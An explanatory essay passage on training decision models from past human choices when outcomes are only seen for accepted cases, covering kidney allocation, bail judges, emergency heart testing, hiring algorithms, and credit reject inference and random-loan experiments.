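Other recent projects rely less on archived decisions. In *A machine learning model to predict optimal antibiotic use*, Radakovich, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had infectious-disease experts assess antibiotic orders afresh and trained a model on those assessments. This takes experts' time, but the model learns from considered judgements.

In Shanghai, Liu and colleagues gave a language model the official package insert for each drug and no past decisions. The model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 of the 151 acceptable ones. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, so the study did not test whether the model could find them. Still, where a written standard exists, checking cases against it may work better than copying the decisions of the people who are supposed to apply it.

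### Which kidneys to offer out of turn

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Many were probably usable at first but deteriorated while staff looked for someone to take them. Staff normally offer a kidney to patients in ranked order, and each patient's transplant centre accepts or refuses. If staff expect too many refusals, they may offer the kidney out of sequence. This can save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

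Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends which kidneys should leave the normal sequence. Its models predict whether a transplant centre will accept a kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. The researchers had records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016–2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. They used 100,674 to train the models, 21,573 to measure uncertainty and 21,574 for the final test. Centres had accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys for one of the first 100 patients.

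The system needs a cut-off for how likely early acceptance must be to keep a kidney in sequence. Pollack and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, because it may go to waste, and a penalty of 0.5 for moving an easy one out, because that is unfair to the patients it bypasses. If p is the chance of early acceptance, keeping the kidney in sequence has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and moving it out has one of 0.5p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so the kidney should stay in sequence when p is higher than that.

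Nobody knows p exactly, so the system acts only if the uncertainty could not change the answer. It uses two sets of readable rules, one from a decision tree and the other from a larger model called a random forest. Each rule picks out a type of kidney. The researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for each type's early acceptance rate and compared it with 2/3:

- For one type with a good quality score and little scarring, the decision tree's interval is 92% to 94%. All of it is above 2/3, so the tree certifies keeping these kidneys in sequence.
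- For one type with a very poor score and heavy scarring, it is 3% to 7%. All of it is below 2/3, so the tree certifies moving them out.
- For a type with a good score but some scarring, it is 49% to 71%. This includes 2/3, so the tree abstains.

The system recommends an action if one set of rules certifies it and the other either certifies it too or abstains. It made a recommendation for 93.5% of the test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%, for which both sets abstained or they certified opposite actions.

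The interval describes a group average, so it can be narrow even when individual kidneys are hard to predict. Where both sets of rules certified the same action, that action matched what had happened 85% of the time. Where only one set certified an action, as was the case for 14% of test kidneys, the match rate was about 58%. For the deferred kidneys, a more complex model that stood in for the human reviewer was right 70% of the time. The system would have had a lower average cost if it had also deferred the 14% to the stand-in, which would have reduced the share it resolved to 79.4%. The 93.5% figure therefore measures how often the system acted rather than deferred, which was probably too often in this case.

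### Auditing the learned rules

Pollack and colleagues recognised that past decisions may have been wrong, so they added a check against medical research. An AI agent selected 18 research papers and two guidance documents and compared them with the 113 rules behind the system's recommendations. It gave each rule one of three verdicts:

- *Decide*: the rule fits the literature, so the system may provisionally act on it. The agent gave this verdict to 62 rules.
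- *Defer*: the evidence is mixed or insufficient, so a physician should review the cases. This applied to 43 rules.
- *Deviate*: newer research or policy supports the opposite of past practice. This applied to eight rules.

After the audit, 86.6% of the resolved kidneys remained eligible for automation, or 81% of all test kidneys. These include some whose original recommendation the audit would reverse.

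All eight reversals would keep kidneys in sequence where the learned rules would move them out. Six concern donors with signs of acute kidney injury. Centres have often refused such donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that the injury alone need not make a transplant less likely to last. Those studies followed only kidneys that doctors had chosen to transplant, so they also have a selective labels problem.

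The prediction that centres will refuse these kidneys may be accurate even if the refusals are mistaken. For one of the eight rules, the interval for early acceptance is 7% to 32%. As the researchers acknowledge, keeping such a kidney in sequence helps only if centres change their behaviour. Otherwise it may go unused while one centre after another turns it down.

The audit was a trial run. The researchers told the agent to be permissive in giving "decide" and "deviate" verdicts, the agent devised its own criteria, and no clinicians checked the results. The audit's value is mainly practical, since doctors can read 113 rules but could not review 21,574 kidneys one by one. Researchers could audit an archive of loan or visa decisions the same way, using law or policy instead of medical papers.

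The test measures how well the system predicts what transplant centres did. Neither the test nor the audit shows whether the matched decisions were right, and the data do not show how patients would have fared with the kidneys that centres refused.

The study also can't show what would happen if the system were used. Of the 2,738 discarded test kidneys with better quality scores, the system would have moved 1,920 out of sequence. Pollack and colleagues suggest that these could have gone to patients, but nobody knows how many centres would have taken them. The researchers had excluded about 16,000 kidneys with signs of out-of-sequence placement, which were the cases most likely to provide evidence on this. If they retrained the system with the same exclusions, they would also exclude every kidney it had moved, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes.

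Conditions have also changed. Centres accepted 71.8% of kidneys early in 2016–2019 but only 57.8% in 2023–2025. The researchers mixed both periods in the training and test data, so they did not test how well rules learned in one period work in the next. One of the certified rules applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it cannot apply to any future kidney. A fairer test would be to train the system on the earlier years and measure how many of the later kidneys it resolves, and how accurately.

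## Checking past decisions against outcomes in courts, hospitals and hiring

The kidney study could not show whether the transplant centres had chosen well. Checking that requires evidence of what would have happened in the cases people turned down. Courts, hospitals and employers sometimes produce such evidence by accident, when chance decides whether a case goes to a strict or a lenient decision-maker. Economists call this a *natural experiment* because it works somewhat like a randomised trial, though nobody designed it.

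### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

Suppose a rota sends 100 defendants to a strict bail judge and 100 others with similar records to a lenient one. The strict judge releases 60, and 6 of them fail to return to court. The lenient judge releases 90, and 12 of them fail to return. How many of the 40 people jailed by the strict judge would have failed to return?

Because the defendants were split between the two judges at random, about the same number in each group would have failed to return if both judges had released everyone. In the lenient judge's group, that number is between 12, if all 10 people she jailed would have returned, and 22, if none would have. The strict judge released 6 people who failed to return, so between 6 and 16 of the 40 he jailed would also have failed to return, or 15% to 40%. His records alone would be consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%.

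This calculation works only if the two groups of defendants are alike. In New York, judges rotate through shifts at five county courthouses, and defendants on a Saturday night may differ from those on a Tuesday morning. Researchers therefore compare judges who covered the same courtroom and the same kind of shift in the same month. They must also assume that a lenient judge affects what defendants do only by releasing them, and not, for example, by explaining the court date more kindly.

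### Bail in New York

The best-known study of this kind is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained a model on New York defendants whom judges had released, to predict who would fail to appear in court, and then simulated using it to decide whom to jail. The model would have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear, the only risk that New York asked its judges to consider.

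The simulation estimated outcomes for people the judges had jailed from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. This would overstate the model's performance if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the file. The quasi-random assignment of judges let Kleinberg and colleagues check for this with the contraction method described earlier, and the model still outperformed the judges. But the percentages come from a simulation in which the model decides every case. A real court, where judges could overrule it, might gain much less.

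According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict the judges' decisions also did better than the judges at reducing crime. This matches Goldberg's result for psychologists. The review takes the model's advantage as a sign that judges give too much weight to striking but uninformative details.

One objection is that judges may be trying to do something other than prevent missed court dates. One may release a risky defendant because he has children at home, and another may jail someone who would certainly return because she fears he will hurt his wife. If so, the model did better than the judges at a task they weren't attempting. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two of the most likely other goals. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve its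 gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for goals that can be measured in the data, but not for others, such as keeping a parent at home with his children.

Judges differ in what they want, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's finding that judges' own preferences explain a meaningful part of the variation in bail outcomes. Differences in strictness are the easiest to handle, because a researcher can compare the model with a judge at the same jailing rate. An agreement rate, by contrast, combines disagreement about how risky someone is with disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

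*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a court experiment that compared judges' decisions with the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA. When judges decided without seeing the recommendation, they agreed with it in about 70% of cases. In 20.7% of cases, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge required only a signature, and the reverse happened in about 9%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much risk justifies cash bail.

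### Could any goals explain the judge's choices?

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, addressed the objection by asking whether any combination of goals and unrecorded information could make a judge's decisions sensible. If none could, the judge is mispredicting.

Without further assumptions, a judge's preferences can always explain the decisions, even if the judge predicts risk accurately. A judge who keeps releasing people with long records of missed court dates might prefer such people to be free. So the test needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that certain facts matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. Rambachan allowed a defendant's race, age or type of charge to affect the judge's goals directly, but assumed that facts such as earlier missed court dates did not.

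Given that assumption, a judge who predicts well should use everything she knows to release the safest people of a given race and age and jail the riskiest. No group she releases should then fail to return more often than a group she jails would have. The strict judge from the rota example jailed 40 people, of whom at most 40% would have failed to return. Suppose he also released some defendants of the same race and age with much worse records, and half of them failed to return. He jailed the safer group and released the riskier one. His impressions in the courtroom can't justify this, because if he had jailed the 40 on a well-founded hunch, more of them would have failed to return.

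An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), gives the details. He applied the test to the 25 busiest of 265 New York judges, who had each decided at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. How many failed depended on what he let them care about:

| Facts that may affect the judge's goals | Judges who failed, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Race | 6 |
| Race and age | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 |

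These counts are corrected for the risk of false alarms when testing many judges at once. Without that correction, 12 to 14 judges failed. The paper's headline figure of "at least 20%" comes from the lowest row of the table, 5 judges in 25, and describes only the busiest judges. It is a lower bound because a judge can make many mistakes that this test is too weak to detect.

The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants as more alike than they were. Their worst errors all involved people in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and at least three-quarters of those errors involved Black defendants. Rambachan's check on judge assignment is less reassuring here, because assignment looked random in every group he examined except young Black defendants, where the imbalance was small.

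He then simulated replacing these judges with a model of outcomes. When the model decided only the cases at the extremes, the results were never worse than the judge's own decisions, whatever the relative weight given to needless jailing and missed court dates, and they were up to 20% better. When the model decided every case, the results could be up to 25% worse. Both figures compare the worst cases that the missing outcomes allow, so the 25% indicates a risk rather than a measured loss. Full automation could do worse probably because, for cases between the extremes, judges know useful things that aren't in the file, and some judges share the policymaker's priorities.

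That is encouraging for automating the clearest cases first, but less so for doing it by copying people, because those are the cases where these judges erred most.

I'd expect a defender of the judges to attack the exclusion restriction, and with some justice.

A judge might go easy on someone with no record out of mercy, whatever the risk, and the test would count this as a mistake. Rambachan therefore says that his result rejects the combination of accurate prediction and the goals he allowed for, but doesn't show which of the two is false. He found similar results when he counted new arrests as failures along with missed court dates, so a simple concern about reoffending doesn't explain the results.

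### Heart attacks that doctors missed

Past decisions are easier to check in medicine than in lending or bail, because a patient whom doctors decide not to test still has a health outcome. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests, a monitored exercise session or a catheter threaded into the heart, are expensive, but a missed blockage can kill.

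The data covered 246,265 visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of these visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients later received a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on part of the data to predict which tests would lead to treatment, then sorted the remaining patients by predicted risk.

On average the testing looked worthwhile, at $89,714 for each year of life saved, and an administrator who checked only the overall success rate would have approved all of it. But the cost varied widely with patients' predicted risk. Tests on the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, while tests on the fifth with the highest risk cost about $46,000. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common cut-off for value.

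Undertesting was harder to establish. Doctors had tested only 38% of patients even in the group that the model rated riskiest. If the model's predictions were right, testing the other high-risk patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times as many as doctors had found in that part of the data. The researchers thought this implausible. Doctors had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), which the model's data did not include. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients, which showed that the doctors had been making good use of information the model lacked.

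So the researchers checked what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death in that period exceeds 2%. Among untested patients in the highest of ten risk bands, the rate was 15.6%, and in the next band it was 6.8%. The doctors' extra information had helped them choose lower-risk patients to leave untested, but these rates were still far too high to justify sending all of them home.

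Doctors seem to have missed the danger in some untested high-risk patients, rather than recognising it and withholding a test for another reason, such as sparing a frail patient an invasive procedure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients with known serious illness. They then looked at high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG, reasoning that a doctor who suspects a heart attack will at least order an ECG, which is cheap and painless, even for someone too frail for surgery. Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, still more than double the guideline figure.

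Their natural experiment compared patients who happened to arrive during shifts when staff ordered more tests with those who arrived when staff ordered fewer. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

That effect is suspiciously large. By one of the paper's measures, a high-risk patient who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts with the highest testing rates and 16.8% on those with the lowest. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. The researchers note that this measure understates how much shifts vary, and they also estimate that 32% of these patients were tested on the top quarter of shifts, against 18% on average. Teams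 that test more might also be better in other ways, but then lower-risk patients should have benefited too, and they didn't.

Some patients need a test and don't get one, but their number is much less certain. The paper's estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number of tests doctors now order. A check on 4.4 million Medicare visits, which used less detailed records, also found both overtesting and undertesting.

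A model trained to copy these doctors would copy both errors, because the errors follow a pattern. The formula that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 facts about the patient, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighed the facts they noticed fairly well but ignored many small clues, and they gave too much weight to textbook symptoms such as chest pain. Telling everyone to test less would not solve the problem, because doctors on shifts with low testing rates skipped useful tests along with useless ones.

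Overuse of medical tests extends beyond one hospital or disease. In *Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2014) studied scans for blood clots in the lung among Medicare patients. Under their assumptions about costs and benefits, 84% of doctors ordered scans whose expected benefit did not justify the cost.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Outcomes are only useful if they measure the right thing. Many US health systems have used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It ranked them by the predicted cost of their care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic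 illnesses than white patients.

The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Closing the gap in illness would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Spending is another record of past decisions, though it looks like an outcome. Each bill exists because a patient reached a doctor and the doctor ordered something. Because the program predicted costs, a health system could defend using it if it only wanted to control costs, but not if it wanted to find the sickest patients. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

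The heart study has a mild version of the same weakness. It counted a test as positive if the patient then received a stent or surgery, which doctors also decide. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that unnecessary treatment would make testing look more useful than it is, so overtreatment can't explain why so many tests looked useless. Their evidence of missed cases depends instead on what later happened to untested patients.

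### A model that overruled the recruiters

Employers face this difficulty at every stage of hiring, because the outcome they usually record is whether a candidate passed the next stage. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) at least tested a model that predicts this outcome in an experiment. A large company had trained the model on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the model's decisions then overrode those of the company's experienced screeners.

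Candidates whom only the model selected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners selected. The interviewers didn't know whether the model, the screeners or both had selected a candidate. The candidates whom only the model selected were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. They included more women, more members of racial minorities, and more people without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience.

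The candidates the model chose did particularly well on leadership and cultural fit, qualities the screeners might plausibly say they had been looking for and that interview scores might miss. Productivity data show that these candidates were not merely good at interviews. Cowgill also searched for a type of candidate that the screeners judged better than the model did, and found none.

Much of the model's advantage came from weighing a few facts better. A simple linear formula recovered 70% to 90% of the productivity gain, which is consistent with Dawes's findings. But Cowgill cautions that it may be impossible to find the right weights for the formula without building the complicated model first.

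The experiment also shows that a model's weights can be misleading about which candidates it helps. A model may score candidates lower for inexperience and still help inexperienced candidates, if the people it replaces penalized inexperience more. In Cowgill's data, the model often gave a characteristic a negative weight but increased hiring of candidates who had it, or the reverse.

### Why inconsistent recruiters make better teachers

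Goldberg's formulas did well because they averaged out people's inconsistency. Cowgill argues that inconsistency is also useful because it produces accidental experiments. For example, a recruiter who usually rejects graduates of unknown colleges might occasionally interview one because he is in a good mood or the pile is short. That creates a little evidence about these graduates, which he would not have if he always rejected them.

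Cowgill's mathematical model describes a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One type of candidate is stronger, but the recruiter is biased towards the other. The records show only who received an offer, so the software treats everyone else as a failure, including people whom nobody interviewed. With invented pass rates of 60% for the stronger type and 30% for the favoured type, 1,000 such choices would produce these records:

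| How often the recruiter interviews the stronger type | Offers to the stronger type | Offers to the favoured type | Type the software learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 300 | Favoured |
| 10% of the time | 60 | 270 | Favoured |
| 30% | 180 | 210 | Favoured |
| 40% | 240 | 180 | Stronger |

In the last row, the recruiter still makes the wrong choice most of the time, but software trained on his record makes the right one. This happens once he picks the stronger type more than a third of the time. Below that, the software follows his leaning in every case. Critics of hiring software fear this outcome, and often cite Amazon's hiring tool, which penalised résumés that mentioned women.

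An employer can lower the threshold greatly by recording who got an interview. In the second row, the stronger type passed 60 of 100 interviews (60%) and the favoured type 270 of 900 (30%), so an analyst can already tell which type is stronger. Interview records are uninformative only when the recruiter's choices never vary. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) concludes that experts may produce worse training data than ordinary staff if they are too consistent.

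Inconsistency in past decisions helps in checking them against outcomes only if it is random, and not a response to something unrecorded, such as an impressive phone call. These accidental experiments are also inefficient, because choosing whom to interview by mood doesn't favor the candidates an employer could learn most about. And they end once software makes the decisions, because it treats identical files the same way.

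### Trying unfamiliar candidates

When decisions no longer vary by accident, a company can vary them deliberately to explore. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared two models for choosing whom to interview for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, based on the data so far. The other also gave a bonus to applicants whose predicted chances were more uncertain.

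Suppose a firm has hired 10% of the people it interviewed from each of two types of applicant. It has interviewed 1,000 people of one type, so the true rate for that type is unlikely to be above about 12%. It has interviewed only 20 of the other, so the true rate could plausibly be 30%. The first model ranks the two types equally. The exploring model ranks them by these upper estimates, so it selects the less familiar type for interviews, and each result reduces the uncertainty. If that type's true rate is no higher than 10%, its advantage in the ranking shrinks as results come in.

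| Who chooses | Interviewed applicants eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model that learns from past hires | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models far outperformed the screeners on hiring. But the model that only learned from past hires more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, while the exploring model more than doubled it, even though it had no diversity target.

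The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which is valid only if the screeners had no useful unrecorded information. There is good reason to believe they had none, since they saw little beyond the résumé and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the applicants strict screeners picked did no better than those lenient screeners picked, which suggests that the strict screeners had no private insight.

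For the same reason, the test was only a partial trial of exploration. The exploring model could learn only from applicants the firm had interviewed, so it got no feedback when it chose someone the screeners had rejected. A live system would learn more but would waste some interviews.

The study seems to contradict Cowgill's, in which a model that did no exploring brought in more unconventional candidates, including minorities. Cowgill's theory suggests a possible explanation. Screeners at his company may have judged such candidates inconsistently enough to leave useful evidence, while Li and colleagues' firm had interviewed too few Black and Hispanic applicants. This is only a guess, because each study covers a single firm, and the jobs and models differed. An employer can't assume that its own records contain enough useful evidence.

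Being hired is also a narrow measure of success, since it depends on the firm's interviewers and on whether the applicant accepts an offer. Screeners may instead have wanted people who would do the job well. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of the people hired. Scores from their models tracked these better than scores from a model trained to imitate the screeners did. This evidence covers only people who got the job, and Li and colleagues call it suggestive. They also got similar results when they predicted offers instead of hires, so the models weren't just finding applicants who would accept because they had no other offers.

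Later employment elsewhere is a more independent measure, because the firm's interviewers have no say in it. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, reports a field experiment in which an AI tool and human recruiters assessed the same recorded interviews. The researchers followed the applicants into the labour market, and the tool's assessments predicted their success there substantially better than the recruiters' did. Other employers' preferences still affect that outcome, so this measure would not reveal a prejudice common to a whole industry.

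## What lending records show about rejected applicants and changed conditions

Lending is the longest-running test of whether past decisions can justify automation. Lenders make millions of similar decisions, and within a few years they learn whether each borrower repaid. But they learn this only for the loans they made, and those loans reflect the rules, habits and economy of their time.

### From copying underwriters to predicting default

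Until about 1990, US mortgage lenders relied on staff called underwriters to judge whether a loan was safe. An underwriter checked each application against fixed limits, such as a cap on monthly payments relative to the borrower's income. If an application broke one limit but looked strong in other ways, she used her judgement.

In the early 1990s some lenders tried to put that judgement into software. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, built a system called CLUES by observing expert underwriters. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month. If CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide funded it without further review, and a human underwriter looked at the rest.

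Copying underwriters' decisions is a problem because underwriters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, point out that mortgage defaults are too rare for one person to see many. If an underwriter approves 500 loans a year and 1% default, she has five defaults to learn from, which is far too few to work out how much a large down payment makes up for a poor credit history.

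Other firms pooled thousands of loan records and predicted default directly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, released in 1995, used rules based on statistics about past loans, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly applied the company's existing manual guidelines. McDonald (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*, credited that system with standardising how people interpreted the guidelines.

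*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) used this difference as a natural experiment. Lenders tended to adopt the system of whichever company they already sold loans to, so their choice probably had little to do with who their borrowers were. Adopting Loan Prospector increased a lender's high loan-to-income lending by about 10% relative to lenders in the same ZIP code that adopted Desktop Underwriter. Automation shortened the average wait from application to closing by only about four days, so the change in rules mattered much more than the faster processing.

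The limit on monthly payments relative to income changed more than any other rule. Underwriters had enforced it for decades, but it added little to statistical models' predictions of default. Foote and colleagues cite the case of a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and would spend nearly 45% of it on her mortgage. Many lenders would have refused her, but an automated system approved her in three days. A model trained to copy underwriters would have learned to refuse people like her.

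The finding about payments needs some caution, because the data came only from loans that underwriters had approved. They may have accepted high payments only from borrowers with other strengths, which would make high payments look safer than they were. Foote and colleagues argue that the result makes sense anyway, because people usually default after their income falls, and a low income at the start does little to predict such a fall.

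### The same loans judged by people and software

In a 2002 study, Gates, Perry and Zorn compared Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector software with human underwriters on nearly 1,000 mortgages. A major lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing programme and sold them to Freddie Mac. Human underwriters rated each loan "accept" or "caution". The researchers then ran the 1995 and 2000 versions of the software on the same loans and checked which borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments by mid-2001.

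The lender had made all these loans, including those that the underwriters rated "caution", so the researchers could see outcomes on both sides of every disagreement. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, give the results, with 1 standing for the average delinquency rate:

| Who rated the loan "accept" | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
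|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Software only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

When the software and the underwriters disagreed, the software was right far more often. Combining the rows shows that the loans the underwriters accepted had a delinquency rate of about 1.03, slightly higher than the 0.96 for loans they rated "caution", so their ratings on these loans were no better than chance. The 2000 version of the software accepted 87% of the loans, compared with the underwriters' 52%, yet the loans it accepted had a lower delinquency rate, about 0.70.

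The 1995 version of the software agreed with the underwriters on only 52% of loans and the 2000 version on 50%, about the rate expected by chance. A manager who judged the software by its agreement rate would have rejected both versions.

The study is limited because Freddie Mac's researchers were evaluating their own company's product, using loans from one lender's programme. The sample excludes anyone that lender turned away. The developers of the 2000 version could also use several years of data from the period when these borrowers were repaying, so its results are less of a forecast than those of the 1995 version.

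Gates, Perry and Zorn also found that the software predicted default better than underwriters did for both minority and non-minority families. Its acceptance rate rose with each improved version, particularly for minority families. When Gates and colleagues ran different versions on applications from 2002, they found a similar rise for low- and moderate-income households, from about 52% accepted with the 1995 version to 83% with the 2002 version. These figures show wider access to loans, but not whether the additional borrowers could repay.

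Better prediction doesn't always widen access to credit. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, Collins, Harvey and Nigro (2002) found that strictly applying one bank's own scoring model led to more refusals among low- and moderate-income households. The effect on any group depends on which facts a model uses and what standard it replaces.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

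Most lenders have no repayment data for the applicants they rejected, so some use a method called reject inference to estimate how those applicants would have repaid, then train a model on all applicants.

One common method is *parcelling*. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to sort everyone into bands by predicted risk. It then assumes a default rate for the refused applicants in each band, often higher than the rate among accepted ones. Here is an example with 2,000 applicants:

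| Predicted risk | Accepted | Accepted who defaulted | Refused | Defaults assigned at the same rate | Defaults assigned at double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 40 (5%) | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium | 400 | 60 (15%) | 200 | 30 | 60 |
| High | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 | 240 |
| Total | 1,300 | 130 (10%) | 700 | 155 (22%) | 310 (44%) |

Suppose the lender chooses to double the rates. In the high-risk band, it picks 240 of the 400 refused applicants at random and records them as defaulters and the other 160 as having repaid. After doing the same for the other bands, it trains a new model on all 2,000 applicants.

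Doubling the rates raised the new model's estimate of the default rate among refused applicants from 22% to 44%. The lender's records fit both figures equally well, so they can't show whether doubling was the right choice. In the earlier example of the loan officer who talked to applicants, the refused group defaulted at 15 times the rate of the approved group with identical files, and few lenders would have guessed a multiplier that high.

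Testing the new model on accepted loans can't check the assumption about rejected applicants, because the test doesn't include them. The lender can check it only by making some loans to people it would normally refuse.

### Lending to a random sample

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way.

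Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the two default rates are typical, between about 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. So most of its refusals were right, but roughly one in five refused applicants would have repaid.

Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so the gap probably arose mainly because the refused applicants had riskier files. At a lender whose staff interview applicants, information that staff used but did not record could widen the gap, and that part would be harder for any model to correct.

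The random loans also gave Kozodoi and colleagues a fair test of reject inference. They trained models in ten ways and had each model choose the safest applicants from the random sample, at acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. These are the average default rates among the chosen applicants for four of the methods:

| How the model treats refused applicants | Default rate among those it chooses |
|---|---|
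| Records them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Uses parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Labels only selected ones (the researchers' method) | 22.1% |

Recording every refused applicant as a defaulter, which treats past refusals as correct, did the most damage. Parcelling made almost no difference by this measure. The researchers' own method builds on *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019). It first sets aside refused applicants who are very similar to accepted ones or very different from them. A simple model then labels only the remaining cases where its predictions are most certain, and a more powerful model is trained on the enlarged data. Most of the gain came from setting cases aside, so it helped not to guess about some people when the accepted loans couldn't support a guess.

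Even this method lowered the default rate by less than two percentage points, and the researchers say reject inference has "modest potential". Using the refused applicants to measure a model's accuracy helped more. Their technique treats each refused applicant's old risk score as a probability of default, simulates outcomes many times, and averages the results. When they estimated a model's AUC from accepted loans alone, the typical error was 0.12. Adding the simulated outcomes reduced it to 0.01. The technique can be used without random loans, but the researchers needed Monedo's random loans to confirm that it worked there.

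The mistake can be much larger than it was at Monedo. In a simulated lending market, Kozodoi and colleagues found that when a model was tested only on accepted applicants, about 1.4% of the people it would choose appeared to default. When it chose from all applicants, about 21% of the people it chose defaulted.

Few researchers have had data like Monedo's. Kozodoi and colleagues cite only one earlier series of studies, by Banasik, Crook and others in the 2000s, which also found that accepted loans gave a misleading picture of a model's accuracy. Cost is an obvious reason such data is rare. About 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad, about 530 more than would have at the usual default rate of 39%. A company that makes small loans may be able to afford this, but a mortgage lender would find it much harder. A lender can reduce the cost by approving only a small fraction of the riskiest applicants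 and giving each one more weight in the analysis.

### When lenders stopped asking questions

A random sample shows how all of today's applicants would repay, but next year's applicants may behave differently. Many models of mortgage default failed for this reason before the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weaker credit. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called *securitisation*. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but they couldn't verify what a loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower or questioning an appraisal. Because investors wouldn't pay more for information they couldn't verify, a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to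 collect it.

Interest rates support this account. The credit score and the relative size of the loan explained 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Lenders seem to have stopped adjusting rates for other things they knew about a borrower.

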